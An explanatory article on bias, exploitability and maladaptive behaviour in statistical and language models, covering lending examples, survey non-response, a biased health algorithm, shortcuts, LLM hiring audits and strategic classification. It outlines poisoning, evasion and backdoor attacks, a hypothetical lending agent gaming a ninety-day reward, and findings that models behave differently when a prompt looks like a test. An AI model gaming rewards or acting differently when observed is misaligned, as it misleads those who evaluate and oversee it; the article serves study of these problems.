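# Biased data, exploitable models and the unwanted behaviour of AI systems that adapt

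## What do bias, exploitability and maladaptive behaviour mean in a statistical model?

A statistical model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data. Its developers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer sets those numbers so that the formula's outputs match past examples. Credit scores, spam filters and face recognition work this way, and so do large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A credit score may have a few dozen parameters, while a language model has billions.

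Because examples determine a model's behaviour, gaps and errors in the examples can cause errors in that behaviour. A bias is a systematic error in a dataset or model that does not average out as the data grow. Exploitability is the degree to which someone who knows or guesses a model's regularities can make it err to their advantage. Maladaptive behaviour fits the data or reward that a system received but harms the people or purpose it serves. All three can arise when a model is fitted in the ordinary way, and a lender's model is a simple example.

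### How a lender fits a model

Suppose a lender holds records of 100,000 past loans. Each record is one example. It contains some facts about the borrower at the time of application (income, existing debt, length of credit history, missed payments) and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. A simple model multiplies each fact *x* by a parameter *w*, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability of default between 0 and 1:

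p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

The parameters are arbitrary at the start, so the predictions are useless. To improve the predictions, the lender needs a measure of how wrong each one is, which statisticians call the loss. If p is the predicted default risk, the usual loss for this model is −ln(p) when the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) when the borrower repaid. For a predicted risk of 10%, the loss is 0.11 if the borrower repays and 2.30 if the borrower defaults.

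Training makes many small corrections to the parameters. For each example, the computer moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The correction to a parameter is proportional to (y − p) times the fact it multiplies, so confident mistakes change the parameters much more than accurate predictions do. The lender's model is finished when the average loss stops falling.

Developers train a language model with the same loop but a far bigger formula. The example is a stretch of text, the outcome is the next word or word fragment, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next word or fragment. This long first stage is called pretraining. A smaller, later stage, called post-training, turns the result into an assistant or an agent, a model that takes actions such as running commands over many steps.

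The procedure uses only past data, so a low average loss on old loans is useful only if next year's applicants resemble the old ones and the same facts still go with the same outcomes. The Covid-19 pandemic upset that assumption for many lenders at once. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) describes an August 2020 survey in which around 35% of banks reported that the pandemic had hurt their models' performance. The survey covered only 26 banks, but they held about 88% of UK bank assets. It classed the size of effects only as "small" or "large", so it cannot show how much worse the predictions became.

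### Launchbury's three weaknesses

*A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes what statistical learning does badly. Its author, John Launchbury, directed the Information Innovation Office at DARPA, the US military's research agency. He placed statistical learning between an older "wave" of AI, in which experts write rules by hand, as in tax software, and a hoped-for later wave, in which systems build explanatory models of the world.

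One complaint was that statistical systems are "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". Launchbury's example was a caption generator that usually did well but produced "A young boy is holding a baseball bat" for a picture that no person would describe that way. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, had made the same point in May 2016. Prabhakar said that the best face recognition systems beat most humans on average but made mistakes "that no human would ever" make, a paraphrase consistent with the remarks in FedScoop's *DARPA director cautions on AI’s limitations*. Such mistakes can persist partly because training lowers the average loss. If the lender's model gives a 1% risk to one borrower who then defaults, that error adds less than 0.0001 to the average loss over 100,000 loans, so correcting it would barely improve the average.

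Launchbury also warned that people can exploit the flaws in such systems, as when an engineer added a carefully designed distortion to a photograph of a panda and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon. He said that in systems that keep learning, "skewed training data creates maladaptation", and gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became offensive within a day because users sent it offensive messages.

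Other parts of the essay are out of date. Launchbury wrote that statistical systems "have minimal capability to reason", and Prabhakar's slides, *Powerful But Limited*, use almost the same phrase. But in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers. Launchbury's claim that statistical systems cannot carry knowledge from one domain to another no longer holds either. His remark that they need 50,000 or 100,000 examples to learn handwriting is still partly true. A language model can learn a new task from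 a few examples in its instructions, but only after pretraining on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

The proof does not remove the three weaknesses. It is reliable because the checkers apply fixed rules to every line, so nobody had to trust Claude on any step. A lender has no such checker and must wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was right. Explanations raise a similar problem. Launchbury complained that the only reason an image classifier could give for answering "cat" was that "cat" had the highest probability. Current models can give long explanations of their answers, but DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda written with other US government bodies, warns that automated explanations of models may be "fluent but unfaithful narratives".

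### Two senses of bias

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate's average value and the true value. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this systematic distortion with random error, which balances out. Suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers default but its records miss one default in ten. The measured rate will be about 9%. Increasing the number of loans from a thousand to ten million reduces the typical random error from about 0.9 of a percentage point to about 0.009, but the bias remains about one percentage point.

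In public debate, "bias" usually means unequal treatment of groups. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which covers both this meaning and the statistical one. The same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh but a large one relative to the United States. Developers may deliberately choose statistically biased data, for instance to keep a healthcare model from preserving an unjust status quo.

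The lender's model can treat groups unequally without any bias in the statistician's sense. The mechanism is noise. Take two groups, A and B, with the same spread of true creditworthiness: an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each applicant's credit score equals the truth plus a random error that averages zero. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.1 in group B. A sensible lender pulls a noisy score towards the group's average, and under the usual bell-curve assumptions it multiplies the score by 1/(1 + noise variance), which is 0.80 for A and 0.45 for B. If the lender approves everyone whose estimated creditworthiness is at least 0.5, it approves about 29% of A and 23% of B. The lender's errors average zero in both groups. (With a cut-off below the average, the noise would raise B's approval rate instead.)

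The ratio between those noise levels, 2.2, comes from *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), which estimated it for minority and non-minority applicants in the US mortgage market. In credit reports on 50 million consumers, a widely used score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income applicants, on a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters above repayers. The main cause was in the data, where "thin" files recorded few loans or few years of history. Fitting a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the gap. In the paper's simulations, scores that were equally precise for both groups would have cut the disparity in approval rates by up to half. That figure depends on the paper's model of how lenders decide, while the gap in accuracy was measured directly.

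A lender that fits its model to loans from a recession may overstate everyone's risk by three percentage points. This is statistical bias, but if two groups have the same distribution of risk, the lender wrongly refuses applicants from both equally often.

Statistical bias and unfairness often go together. If the lender's records lose repayments from only one group, the model will overstate that group's risk, and this statistical error will be unfair to the group. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) argues that statistical biases can produce morally important bias in this way, and that the dispute over whether "algorithms themselves" can be biased requires distinguishing the several meanings of "bias". In the noise example, the errors within each group average out, but the difference in accuracy between the groups does not shrink as more people apply. In that respect the difference is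 also systematic, so it counts as a bias in the wider sense.

### What an attacker can reach

Anyone who can guess a regularity in a model can exploit it. For example, a loan applicant who suspects that the lender's model gives great weight to credit card balances may pay one down just before applying and run it up again afterwards. This changes the model's input but not its parameters, and each use of the trick affects only one decision.

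An attacker who can add false repayments to the records of past loans can change the model's parameters at the next training run, and therefore its decisions about other people. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they occur. It calls tampering at the training stage "poisoning", and modifying a finished model's inputs to change its predictions "evasion". A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. It normally requires both kinds of access, because the attacker plants the behaviour through the training data and later supplies the input that triggers it.

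An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as well as their access to it. An attacker with full knowledge of the model and its training data can search for weak points directly, while one who can only submit queries has to infer them from the answers. The lender cannot rely on secrecy or a proven defence. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

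The number of people with each kind of access depends on the system. Anyone who applies for a loan can choose inputs, but few people can edit the lender's records. A language model's training text comes largely from the public internet, where many people can write. If a model learns from its own conversations, as Tay did, every user's input also becomes training data.

### Frozen models and changing ones

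The lender can freeze its model at release, so that the parameters stay fixed until someone replaces them. That makes the model easier to test, but it does not guarantee that the whole system will go on behaving as it did in the test. Several things can change:

- **Parameters**, if the lender refits the model every month on its newest loans.
- **Memory.** An agent that handles applications may keep notes on earlier cases and read them before deciding the next one, so its decisions can change while its parameters do not.
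- **Tools**, such as an outside service that the agent calls to verify income.
- **Workflow**: the order of the steps, which cases go to a person, which model checks another's work.
- **The world that supplies the data.** Here the change happens entirely outside the system.

A system adapts when its own experience changes its behaviour, through its parameters, memory, tools or workflow. *AI Forge* describes agents as running in loops of goal-setting, planning, tool use and memory updates, and DARPA wants research on failures that build up through "a gradual drift in behavior" and are hard to trace afterwards. The document is a list of research problems, so it shows what US officials regard as unsolved, but not how often such failures happen.

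Credit scores provide a measured example of how a change in the outside world affects a model's output. During the pandemic, the US government paused payments on federal student loans and marked many overdue loans as current. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the median score rose from 501 to 575 in a year among borrowers who had been behind on their loans in 2019 but not in default. Payments restarted in October 2023, but missed payments stayed off credit reports for another year. By the end of that period, 9.7 million borrowers were past due.

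According to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026), reporting resumed in early 2025 and about 3.6 million borrowers then defaulted within two quarters. Their average score fell from 567 in the third quarter of 2024 to 476 at the end of 2025. A lender with a frozen model would have treated a 567 in 2024 the same as a 567 in 2019, although the borrower in 2024 could have missed a year of payments. The New York Fed's economists studied credit files, not lenders' models, so the harm to lending decisions is an inference. That harm was probably small across the whole market, because delinquent and newly defaulted student borrowers make up only about 2% of people with credit files.

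### Maladaptive behaviour

Suppose the lender had refitted its model in early 2023 on car loans from the previous three years. Borrowers with student debt had no monthly payments on it during that time, so they had more money for the car. If student debt had little effect on repayment in those records, training would have lowered the average loss by reducing the weight on student debt. Once student debt payments restarted, the lender would have been approving car loans that some borrowers could no longer afford.

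That behaviour is maladaptive even though every record was accurate, nobody attacked the lender, and the learning algorithm worked as intended. Danks and London point out that a neutral learning algorithm can yield a badly skewed model simply because its training data are skewed. Tay's users acted with malice, but under this definition behaviour is maladaptive if it fits what the system received and does harm, whatever the users' motives. An ordinary programming error, such as reading monthly income as annual income, may do just as much harm, but the resulting decisions are not maladaptive because they do not come from the data or the reward.

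A reward can mislead in the same way as a record. If the lender scores an agent on how many of its loans are still in good standing after ninety days, the agent may learn to favour borrowers who default in the fourth month. *AI Forge* calls such cases "failures of intent", as opposed to classic software bugs. These failures include objectives that do not capture what people meant and abilities that worked in training but fail in a new situation.

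Whether a model's behaviour is maladaptive also depends on whose purpose it is judged against. If a lender decides that applicants with little credit history are not worth the trouble, a model that rejects them serves the lender but harms the applicants. In the mortgage market, the two interests overlap more than this example suggests. When Blattner and Nelson simulated credit scores that were equally precise for minority and majority applicants, nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants were loans that had been worth making all along.

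## How does a large dataset make a model biased, and why does more data not cure it?

Adding loan records reduces the random error in a lender's model but not its bias, which comes from faults in the way people compiled the dataset. If the dataset leaves out a certain kind of borrower, or records something slightly different from what the lender wants to know, adding more records compiled the same way will repeat the fault.

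Four such faults are common: people missing from the data, labels that record a substitute for what the model is meant to predict, features that stand in for group membership, and shortcuts. All four can arise without an attacker deliberately inserting bias or a model's decisions distorting its later data, though both also happen.

### Missing people

Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), worked out exactly how far off an average is when people are missing from the data. An agency had asked which it should trust more, a 5% survey sample or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population.

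Take a population of N people. Each person has a value Y, say 1 for someone who supports a certain candidate and 0 for someone who does not. Let R be 1 if the dataset includes the person and 0 if it does not, and let f be the share of the population that the dataset includes. The average of Y in the dataset equals the population average of R × Y divided by f. Subtracting the true average gives the error:

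error = (average of RY − f × average of Y) / f

The bracket is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of Y. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded answers are true.

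Suppose a dataset includes 1% of the people eligible to vote in the United States in 2016, about 2.3 million, and half of the electorate supports the candidate, so that σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, which most researchers would round to zero, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The textbook margin of error for 2.3 million respondents is 0.06 of a point, so a pollster who relied on it would have far too much confidence in the estimate.

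A simple random sample of m people has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting that equal to the square of the error above and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m ≈ f/(1 − f) ÷ ρ²

Here that is 0.0101 ÷ 0.000025, or about 404. The 2.3 million people are about as informative as 400 chosen at random, and another 2.3 million recruited the same way would add the equivalent of only about 400 more. The correlation in the example is realistic. In a large 2016 election survey, Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump, which means his supporters were very slightly less likely to appear in the data as supporters.

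Random sampling works well because it keeps ρ down to about 1/√N, which is 0.00007 for an electorate of 230 million. When people choose for themselves whether to respond, nothing keeps ρ that small. Very high coverage helps, and *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post on the problem, notes that a 99% sample would have almost no error even if it were somewhat biased. But few datasets have nearly that much coverage. With ρ at 0.05, an estimate from data on half the electorate, 115 million people, would be only as accurate as one from 400 random respondents.

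Nobody can estimate ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. Estimating it requires an outside benchmark, such as the US authorities' count of Covid vaccine doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared that count with three surveys that asked about first doses. A survey of Facebook users run with the Delphi research group had about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 per wave, and a panel run by Axios and Ipsos about 1,000. In April 2021 the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. By mid-May it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and the Axios and Ipsos panel by 4.2.

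The official count also had errors, and Bradley and colleagues allowed for up to 10% either way. An error that large could explain no more than 10 of the 17 points.

Part of the error came from groups that were underrepresented. Ipsos recruited by post and gave tablets to panel members who had no internet at home. The Facebook survey adjusted its results for age and gender but not for education or race. In March 2021, people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its adjusted sample but 39% of US adults, and less-educated people were less likely to have had a vaccine. Household Pulse adjusted for education and race but was still off by 14 points. Either its respondents differed from other people in ways the adjustments did not cover, or some of them misreported.

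Meng's identity is about averages, and he left predictions about individuals for later work. It is still relevant to fitted models, because a flexible model's prediction for a given type of borrower tends towards the average outcome among the recorded borrowers of that type. If the missing borrowers of that type default more often than the recorded ones, the predicted default rate will be too low, however many records the lender has. The lender avoids this error only if the facts in its file account for the whole difference between the people it recorded and the people it did not, a condition that Household Pulse shows is hard to meet.

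The problem is worse for language models. Text from the web over-represents certain languages, cultures and perspectives. According to the review *AI biases as asymmetries*, the scale and variety of this text make the imbalances harder to detect and measure than in older kinds of training data. There is also no official count of what people think or how they write that could serve as a benchmark, as the vaccination figures did.

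### Labels that record a substitute

A dataset can include everyone and still record the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million Americans a year. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the developer trained the program to predict each patient's costs the following year, since insurers record costs precisely and sick people usually cost more. The program did not use race as an input.

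The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment (the 97th percentile), Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed this to barriers such as transport and time off work, lower trust, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

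A count of diagnosed conditions is also an indirect measure of need, since a patient who never sees a doctor gets no diagnosis. The researchers therefore checked laboratory results and vital signs. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically enrolled group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors who could see the scores and overrule them made little difference. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

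The follow-up to the hospital study is the clearest evidence here that more data do not help. The study had about 50,000 patients. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same patients, inputs and training method but changed the label to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

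Adding more facts about each patient can even worsen the bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which inputs the model should have in this case. Suppose that people who live far from a hospital are just as ill as others but use it less. Adding distance to the model then improves its predictions of cost but lowers those patients' scores.

### Features that stand in for a group

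Dropping race from the inputs did not prevent the bias in the health program, and it is generally a weak remedy. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain why in a 2020 commentary, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Their example is a parole model that cannot use ethnic origin but can use the number of previous offences. If police have historically watched one group more closely, that number partly reflects how closely each group was policed. The developers can then either keep biased data or discard nearly all their data.

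A model can recover a column that its developers deleted. Suppose managers have always marked applicants from group B down by 10 points out of 100, and a model is trained on their marks using data that includes each applicant's neighbourhood but not their group. Nine in ten applicants from the east side belong to B, compared with one in ten from the west side. If the applicants are otherwise alike, the best-fitting model takes 9 points off everyone from the east and 1 point off everyone from the west. Applicants from group A who live in the east therefore lose 9 points as well. Adding a million more applicants would only make the estimate of that 8-point gap more precise. Adding columns such as school or first name would help the model predict who belongs to B, which would push B's penalty back towards the full 10 points.

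A name alone can be enough to bias a model's hiring decision. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers and answer "yes" or "no" to applicants for 6,006 real US job postings. For each posting they wrote four pairs of profiles. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's 2023 model, accepted applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. It accepted only the White-sounding applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding one in 443. Gao and colleagues based their design on a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, in which human employers had shown a gap of 1.6 points.

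### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. The standard example is an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of deep learning, the family of methods behind current AI, are symptoms of this one problem. They pointed to related findings about how animals and students learn.

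The lender's training procedure also explains why a model learns to rely on the grass. The procedure corrects each parameter in proportion to the error and to the fact that parameter multiplies. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows (y = 1) from camels (y = 0), and every training photo shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The background is easy to measure, with a value of +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The animal's shape is harder to extract, so its signal is weaker, at +0.2 for a cow and −0.2 for a camel. Both features are perfectly reliable in these photos.

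Every correction then moves the background weight five times as far as the shape weight. By the time the weights have grown from zero to 5 and 1, the classifier gives a cow on grass a 99.5% chance of being a cow. The remaining error, y − p, is about 0.005, so training has almost stopped. For a cow on a beach, the sum is −5 + 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.8%. The shape feature alone could have classified every photo correctly, but its weight stayed small because the background feature removed the error that would have made it grow.

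More photos of cows in fields leave the ratio at five to one. Photos of cows on sand would change it, because predicting from the background gives the wrong answer there and leaves a large error to correct. Real neural networks are far more complicated, but *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes how they also tend to learn easy features when those are enough to classify the training images. Researchers have also tested this by adding artificial, easily learned patterns to training images. Models trained on them do terribly on clean test images, even though the training images also contained the objects themselves.

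Developers normally check a model on examples held back from training. If those come from the same collection, the held-back cows are standing on grass too, and the classifier above gets every one right. A larger test set from the same source would make the developers more confident without revealing the shortcut. To catch it, they need photos from a different source, or photos in which they have deliberately broken the link between animal and background.

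### What audits of language models have found

The 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or later, behaved differently from GPT-3.5-turbo. Nine favoured the Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, though two of those gaps were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four had no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

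Gao and colleagues think that post-training changed the direction. If so, which is plausible, a comparatively small amount of chosen data outweighed a tendency learned from an enormous amount of text. But they did not test this explanation, and their evidence from before 2024 comes from a single model.

Larger gaps appear when the task looks more like real hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture from careers pages, and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by race or gender by up to 12% in models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but failed in this more realistic one. Neutralising the patterns in each model's internal activity that tracked race and gender reduced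 the differences to below 2.5% in every case.

The wording of the job advert also affects how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Adverts written in "agentic" language, which stresses drive and independence, lowered the scores of female candidates, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coded exclusionary wording lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's demographic group. Few real applications carry such a label, so the size of these effects may differ in real hiring.

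Some apparent bias may be a general sensitivity to small changes in the input. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, had models summarise résumés and rank applicants. Changes that signalled race or gender altered the rankings, but in some ranking models, changes unrelated to either altered them about as much. An auditor who changed only names would attribute the whole effect to discrimination.

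Language models also favour text written by language models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. Human judges made the same choices without knowing who had written what. The figures are the percentage of choices that went to the machine-written description:

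| Item | GPT-4's text: humans | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: humans | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| Papers | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

The human sample in the comparison is small, with 13 research assistants in all and six judging each type of item. Human preferences also vary. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that people do not always prefer human writing, particularly when they cannot tell where a text came from. A different panel might well close the gaps for papers and films, but the choice of judges is unlikely to explain the 53-point gap for products.

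The same bias could keep people from getting jobs. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, had several models rewrite them, and asked the models to compare the versions. After controlling for quality, they found a bias of 67% to 82% towards a model's own version over the human one for most of the models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

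"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for much of this, because a model that prefers its own résumé to a human's might favour machine prose in general rather than its own in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) separated the two using Laurito and colleagues' data, in which each of five models judged text from all five. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal and the judge's general habits would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons between models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés over those of two rivals, while GPT-4o had no consistent preference.

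Żatuchin also found that the order of the two texts alone decided the choice for a median of 40% of items in the runs that recorded this effect. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so the effect pulls the percentages towards 50 and would tend to hide a preference for machine-written text.

That preference looks like a shortcut that uses polished style as a proxy for quality, but none of these experiments traced it to the training data.

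### Audits and real use

Almost all of these results come from prompts that researchers wrote, and critics doubt that such tests predict how a model behaves in actual use. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) gives them some support. It found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when a prompt was obviously a test or mentioned gender. The paper suggests that models' training data now contains many bias tests. It varied the prompts crudely and covered only English pronouns, so this is early evidence. *BiAxisBias* (2026) argues more broadly that any bias score reflects the prompt as well as the model. It therefore treats each prompt as a single observation and averages over a planned range of prompts, though the resulting score still depends on the method.

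The best reply so far comes from *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which accepts that audits have put control ahead of realism. It measured bias on both synthetic and real-world text and found that the results correlated strongly. This supports using synthetic text to find out which biases a model has. It is weaker support for assuming that a gap measured in an audit would be the same size at an employer, and the 12% differences that appeared once researchers added realistic detail suggest that simple audits can underestimate bias.

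Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this problem because they had the live program's inputs and scores and knew what happened to the patients. The hiring audits had no such records from an employer. Some may come out in court. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

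## How can someone exploit a bias the model already has?

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to help choose its pupils. Once parents learned of the rule, some would fill an attic with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a theory of how people respond to a model used to judge them. The parents exploit the link between books and school performance without breaking a rule or tampering with the school's data. That link held only while parents had no reason to buy books just to get a child admitted.

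### The price of a better score

The theory describes a game with two moves. First the institution publishes its rule. Then each person may change their features, at a cost, before the institution applies the rule to them. A person with features x picks new features y to maximise

value of the decision on y − cost of changing x into y

People the rule already accepts don't change anything. Everyone else looks for the easiest change that would get them accepted, and makes it if acceptance is worth the effort.

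Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a credit score of 600 or more. Approval is worth 3 units to the applicant, and raising a score by 20 points costs 1 unit. An applicant at 560 spends 2 units to gain 3, while an applicant at 540 would spend 3 to gain 3 and so has no reason to raise their score. Everyone above 540 therefore gets a loan, although the lender meant to require a score of 600.

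A lender that expects this can raise the cutoff to 660. Only applicants who start above 600 will then find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff, so the lender again approves almost exactly the people it wanted. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution can learn such a rule from examples and get as close as it likes to the best possible accuracy. The institution has to know the costs at least roughly. In simulations using review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimate was partly wrong.

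Hardt and colleagues argued that keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, partly because details leak. For instance, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that self-published romance authors traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

### Who pays when the bar goes up

With the bar at 660, an honest applicant at 620 has to spend 2 units to get a loan that used to require no gaming. An applicant who cannot afford that gets no loan. Milli and colleagues call the average cost that qualified people must pay to be accepted the "social burden". The new bar raises the average cost for qualified applicants below 660 from zero to 1.5 units, if their scores are evenly spread.

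Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in their model. An institution can improve on the accuracy of its original rule only by raising the bar, and a higher bar always puts a greater burden on qualified people. The lender does not bear that burden, so it has no financial reason to stop short of 660.

The burden is also uneven. Applicants in group A might gain 20 points per unit, as before, while those in group B gain only 10, perhaps because they have no savings to pay down a card. Group A could then raise their scores by up to 60 points, and group B by up to 30.

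| Bar | Group A gets loans from | Group B gets loans from |
|---|---|---|
| 630 | above 570 | above 600 |
| 645 | above 585 | above 615 |
| 660 | above 600 | above 630 |

No single cutoff is right for both groups. At 645, the lender approves some unqualified people in A and refuses some qualified people in B. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) derives this pattern for groups with unequal costs.

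Subsidising group B, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off, as Hu and colleagues showed. In the example, suppose most applicants near the bar belong to B, so the lender sets it at 630. The lender then pays enough of B's costs that both groups gain 20 points per unit, and moves the bar to 660, where it can now sort everyone correctly. Only the lender benefits. A group B applicant at 610 used to spend 2 units and now spends 2.5, even with the subsidy. One at 640 used to spend nothing and now spends 1. In group A, those between 570 and 600 lose their loans and those between 600 and 660 spend more.

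These results assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly, which Milli and colleagues concede is unlikely. They checked another of their assumptions on 301,536 real credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who repaid, so a higher bar would put more of the burden on Black borrowers. They assumed how hard it is to raise a score rather than measuring it, so the analysis supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

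### Features that predict well and break easily

An institution can also give less weight to features that are easy to change. A social network that ranks pages, for example, might largely ignore the number of likes. But the institution has to know what the features are, and in an image classifier no person chose them.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. One example is the panda image that a classifier labelled a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such attacks work because models rely on real patterns in the data that people cannot see.

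A pattern can be both informative and fragile. Suppose that photos of cats and dogs have 10,000 pixels each. Every pixel's brightness is on average 0.02 above some midpoint in cat photos and 0.02 below it in dog photos, but varies independently from photo to photo with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is nearly useless for telling the animals apart, but the sum of all the pixels, measured from the midpoint, averages +200 for cats and −200 for dogs with a standard deviation of only 100, so its sign identifies the animal 97.7% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel of the cat photos by 0.04, a tiny fraction of the normal variation, their average sum becomes −200 and the rule gets 97.7% of them wrong.

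Ilyas and colleagues defined the distinction formally. Each image x has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and a feature f turns the image into a number. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. The sum of the pixels is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, for the same reason that it rewards shortcuts.

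Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. The researchers picked a wrong class at random for each training photo, altered the photo very slightly until a standard model assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new dataset looked full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as ships. They then trained a new model on this dataset and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photos. The new model got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a model trained on the original data.

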